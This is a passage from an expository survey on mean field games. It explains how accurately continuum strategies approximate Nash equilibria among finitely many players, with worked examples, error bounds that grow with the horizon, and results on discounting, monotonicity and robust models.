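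3. A player who deviates changes the average by an amount of order $1/n$. The others' states shift in response and the shifts accumulate, but over a fixed time they remain of order $1/n$, whatever the new strategy is.
4. The deviator therefore faces nearly the forecast distribution, and the original strategy was a best response to that.

The random variation corresponds to $\alpha$, and the player's own effect to $\gamma$, in the earlier bound of $2L\alpha + L\gamma$ for players who respond to a forecast. As in SummLearn, the crowd's randomness matters far more than the player's influence on it.

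The second step is where time enters. Let $g(t)$ be the average gap between players and their twins. It grows at a rate of at most $Cg + c/\sqrt{n}$ for some constants $C$ and $c$, and a standard inequality called Gronwall's lemma gives

$$g(T) \le \frac{c}{C\sqrt{n}}\left(e^{CT} - 1\right).$$

If both constants are 1, this is $1.7/\sqrt{n}$ for $T = 1$ but about $147/\sqrt{n}$ for $T = 5$. Keeping it below 0.01 takes about 30,000 players for $T = 1$ and 217 million for $T = 5$.

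The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate applies to deviators whose action depends only on the time and their own state. Huang and colleagues prove that the gain from deviating still tends to zero when a deviator can watch everyone's state, but they give no rate. This result also requires that the others' effect on a player only adds to, or multiplies, the effect of the player's own state and action.

*Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) proves the same rate for games with quadratic costs in which some shocks hit all players at once. But quadratic costs can allow a better rate. *Linear quadratic mean field games* (2021) gives approximate equilibria with an error of order $1/n$.

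The shops show how this is possible. With a hundred shops, the average starting price is typically off by 0.1, so the average new price is off by 0.05. A shop that could see all the starting prices would adjust its own price by a further 0.025, but it would save only 0.00125 because its cost curve is flat at the bottom. With $n$ shops, the saving is about $1/(8n)$, because it is proportional to the square of an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. On the two roads, a driver has to choose between two definite actions, so the possible saving is proportional to the error itself.

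### Small on average or small for everyone

These results bound a player's expected gain from deviating, usually averaged over the player's starting state. Suppose that deviating gains a player 50 in one starting state out of 10,000 and nothing in the others. The expected gain is 0.005, but a player who starts in the exceptional state has a strong reason to deviate. A bound on the average still implies the looser kind of equilibrium that allows exceptions. If the expected gain is at most 0.0001, a player has at most a 1% chance of being able to gain more than 0.01.

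Djete and Touzi found that nearly all the earlier work gives only average guarantees. They instead study the largest gain over all players and all starting states. The two kinds of guarantee agree when the possible states are bounded, so the difficulty comes from extreme states. If payoffs depend on average wealth in a population of 10,000, a player with a wealth of 10,000 contributes 1 to the average. Halving that player's wealth would lower the average by 0.5, so the influence bound $\gamma$ is not small for this player even though the population is large.

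Djete and Touzi prove that the largest gain tends to zero if the game changes at most in proportion to a capped distance between the old and new distributions of players' states. This distance is the average distance players move from their states in one distribution to their states in the other, with any move longer than 1 counted as 1. The cap makes the condition stricter, but it also means that one player can change the distance by at most $1/n$, however extreme their state. A game that depends on average wealth fails the condition, because a single fortune can change the average by any amount. A game can satisfy it if it depends smoothly on average wealth with each player's wealth counted only up to 1,000.

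Without the cap, Djete and Touzi prove a weaker guarantee, called an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-Nash equilibrium. Here $\delta$ is an exponent, unrelated to the constant of a Lipschitz game. No player who starts within a distance $n^\delta$ of the origin can gain more than $\varepsilon$, but players who start further out may gain any amount. If the distance between populations averages the $p$-th powers of the moves, a player who starts at distance $n^\delta$ contributes about $n^{\delta p}/n$ to that average. This contribution tends to zero only if $\delta < 1/p$, which is the condition in the theorem.

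With a million players, $p = 1$ and $\delta = \tfrac12$, the guarantee covers every player who starts within 1,000 of the origin. Each of them contributes at most 0.001 to the population average. If starting states have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, on average at most one player starts farther out. The guarantee therefore leaves out few players unless extreme starting states are common.

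Neither theorem gives a rate at which the largest gain shrinks. The gain is still an average over the shocks after the start, so a player may regret the strategy once those shocks are known.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

A simple game shows that the exponential growth allowed by the upper bound in Gronwall's lemma can actually occur.

Suppose $n$ people live on the two banks of a river, and each starts on a bank chosen by a fair coin. Let $D$ be the share of people on the left bank minus the share on the right. In each period, every person independently chooses the left bank with probability $(1 + \lambda D)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1, so for $\lambda > 1$ a majority on either bank tends to grow. Each person also bets on a bank in every period and receives a payoff equal to the share of people on that bank.

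In a continuum, $D$ is always zero, both bets pay one half, and betting by the toss of a coin is a mean field equilibrium. With finitely many people, $D$ starts with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out new randomness, the error $e_t$ after $t$ periods follows the recursion

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t, \qquad e_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_t = \frac{\lambda^t}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

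With 10,000 people and $\lambda = 2$, the error starts at 0.01, a split of 5,050 to 4,950. After six periods it is 0.64, a split of 8,200 to 1,800, and one period later everybody is on the same bank. From then on, someone who always bets on their own bank gets 1 per period, compared with an average of one half for someone who bets by coin toss. Over 100 periods, always betting on one's own bank gains about 47 more than the coin toss. With a million people, everybody would end up on the same bank only three periods later, and the gain would be about 45.

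The table shows how many players are needed to keep $e_t$ at 0.01 or less.

| Growth factor $\lambda$ | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 67,000 | 453,000 | 138 million |
| 2 | 10 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{34}$ |

New randomness in each period makes matters somewhat worse. If every period adds another $1/\sqrt{n}$, the error becomes

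$$e_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\lambda^{t+1} - 1}{\lambda - 1},$$

which is less than twice as large when $\lambda = 2$. When $\lambda = 1$ it is $(t+1)/\sqrt{n}$, and when $\lambda < 1$ it never exceeds $1/\big((1-\lambda)\sqrt{n}\big)$, however long the game lasts.

### How many players are enough

An earlier theorem, in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016), established that mean field strategies are approximate equilibria when there are enough players, but not how many that is. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, answer the question for games with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\lambda$ be the most that one period can multiply a difference between two distributions when everyone keeps the same strategy. Over $H$ periods, the gain from deviation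 is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\lambda^H - 1}{\lambda - 1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H^3}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{when } \lambda = 1.$$

The last factor comes from the recursion with new randomness. One factor of $H$ arises because errors in the distribution also affect the deviator's own future states, and the other because the deviator collects rewards in every period. Even without amplification, a guarantee of 1% of the largest possible total reward requires $10{,}000\,H^4$ players, ignoring constants, or 100 million for ten periods.

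Yardim and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a game with six states and two actions in which the gain is at least proportional to $H$ unless $n$ is at least proportional to $2^H$. As on the river, the population has two sides, and a small imbalance grows until everyone is on the same side. The extra states allow rewards for which random choice is the only mean field equilibrium. On the river, betting on one's own bank is also an equilibrium.

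The rewards and movements in this game are both Lipschitz in the distribution, with constants that do not depend on $H$. So this smoothness, which is enough in a one-period game, does not suffice over a long horizon. But the lower bound requires movements that depend on the crowd. In many models, the crowd affects only rewards, as when a busy place is unpleasant but no harder to reach. Then $\lambda$ is at most 1, and the bound of order $H^3/\sqrt{n}$ applies.

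A good approximate equilibrium may exist even where the mean field strategy fails. Yardim and colleagues remark that for long horizons their game has another strategy, the same in every period, and that a player could gain only about $(\log n)/H$ per period by deviating from it. The continuum model does not capture this strategy because a continuum of players never tips to one side.

Finding a mean field equilibrium can also be hard. The problem is PPAD-complete with only two periods, even if the crowd affects only rewards. In games without a last period, even finding a distribution that stays constant under a given strategy can be PPAD-complete.

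### Discounting and stability

Discounting makes distant errors count for less. Suppose a reward one period later is worth $\beta$ times as much, with $\beta$ below 1, and players look for an equilibrium in which the distribution stays constant. If the dynamics never amplify differences, Yardim and colleagues bound the gain by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta)^3\sqrt{n}}.$$

Without that condition the rate itself can deteriorate. In a variant of their six-state game, the error doubles every two periods, while discounting multiplies its weight by $\beta^2$. If $2\beta^2 > 1$, the later errors matter more than the earlier ones. The error reaches full size after about $\log_2 n$ periods, and discounting then reduces it to

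$$\beta^{\log_2 n} = n^{-\log_2(1/\beta)}.$$

For $\beta = 0.9$ this is about $n^{-0.15}$. With a million players it is 0.12, compared with 0.001 for $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes nearly four million times as many players.

Other work replaces the limit on amplification with monotonicity conditions similar to the one that bounded the distance between Nash and Wardrop equilibria. Under these conditions, the players' best choices bring diverging paths back together. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility* (2023) uses such a condition to prove that exact Nash equilibria of the finite games approach the mean field equilibrium at an explicit rate, even with an infinite horizon. This is the converse of bounding what a player can gain by deviating from a mean field strategy, but it shows that the approximation can remain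 accurate over a long horizon.

Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli (2025), in *A non-asymptotic approach to monotone stochastic differential games with many players*, work directly with finitely many players instead of a continuum. They compare equilibria of the same game in which players have different information, for example only their own state or everyone's. When interactions are weak, the resulting paths are close, and the main estimates do not depend on the number of players. Their method also covers networks in which each player interacts with only some of the others. *A priori estimates and large population limits for some nonsymmetric Nash systems* (2024) suggests that monotonicity may be enough to make the estimates independent of both the number of players and the horizon, but leaves the proof to future work. These results are consistent with the exponential lower bound, which is a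 worst case over all Lipschitz games.

### When players do not know the dynamics

In the models so far, players know exactly how states change. In *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, Wang (2026) assumes that they know only a set of possible transition probabilities for each state, action and distribution. Each player judges a strategy by its worst case over this set. A robust mean field equilibrium consists of a strategy, a constant distribution and worst-case transition probabilities that are consistent with one another.

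Wang proves that such an equilibrium exists under standard continuity conditions, but these conditions do not make it an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. In one example, a player can gain more than a fixed positive amount by deviating, however many players there are. The mean field calculation holds the distribution constant, whereas the worst case in the finite game covers everyone's transitions together. In that worst case, all the other players may move in the same direction, which can harm one player by shifting the whole distribution. Adding players does not average out this shift because the moves are not independent.

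Wang's main approximation theorem rules this out by assuming that, whatever strategy a deviator uses, the probabilities of what they meet in each period approach those in the mean field model as $n$ grows. The robust strategy is then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for any $\varepsilon > 0$ once there are enough players. The theorem gives no rate, so a planner cannot use it to work out how many players are enough for a given $\varepsilon$.

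Wang obtains a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ by also assuming that rewards are Lipschitz in the distribution and that the error after $t$ periods is at most $C(1+t)/\sqrt{n}$ for some constant $C$. The second assumption allows errors to accumulate steadily, as in the case $\lambda = 1$, but not exponentially. If rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, their Lipschitz constant and $C$ are both $1$, and the discount factor is $0.9$, the bound is $600/\sqrt{n}$. Total discounted rewards can then be as large as $10$, and reducing the bound to $0.1$ requires 36 million players.

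In Wang's simulation, players on a ring of states choose whether to stay or move clockwise, and they dislike crowded states. The gain from deviation falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts. But the sets of possible transitions do not depend on the distribution of players, so the simulation does not test the case in which they do.
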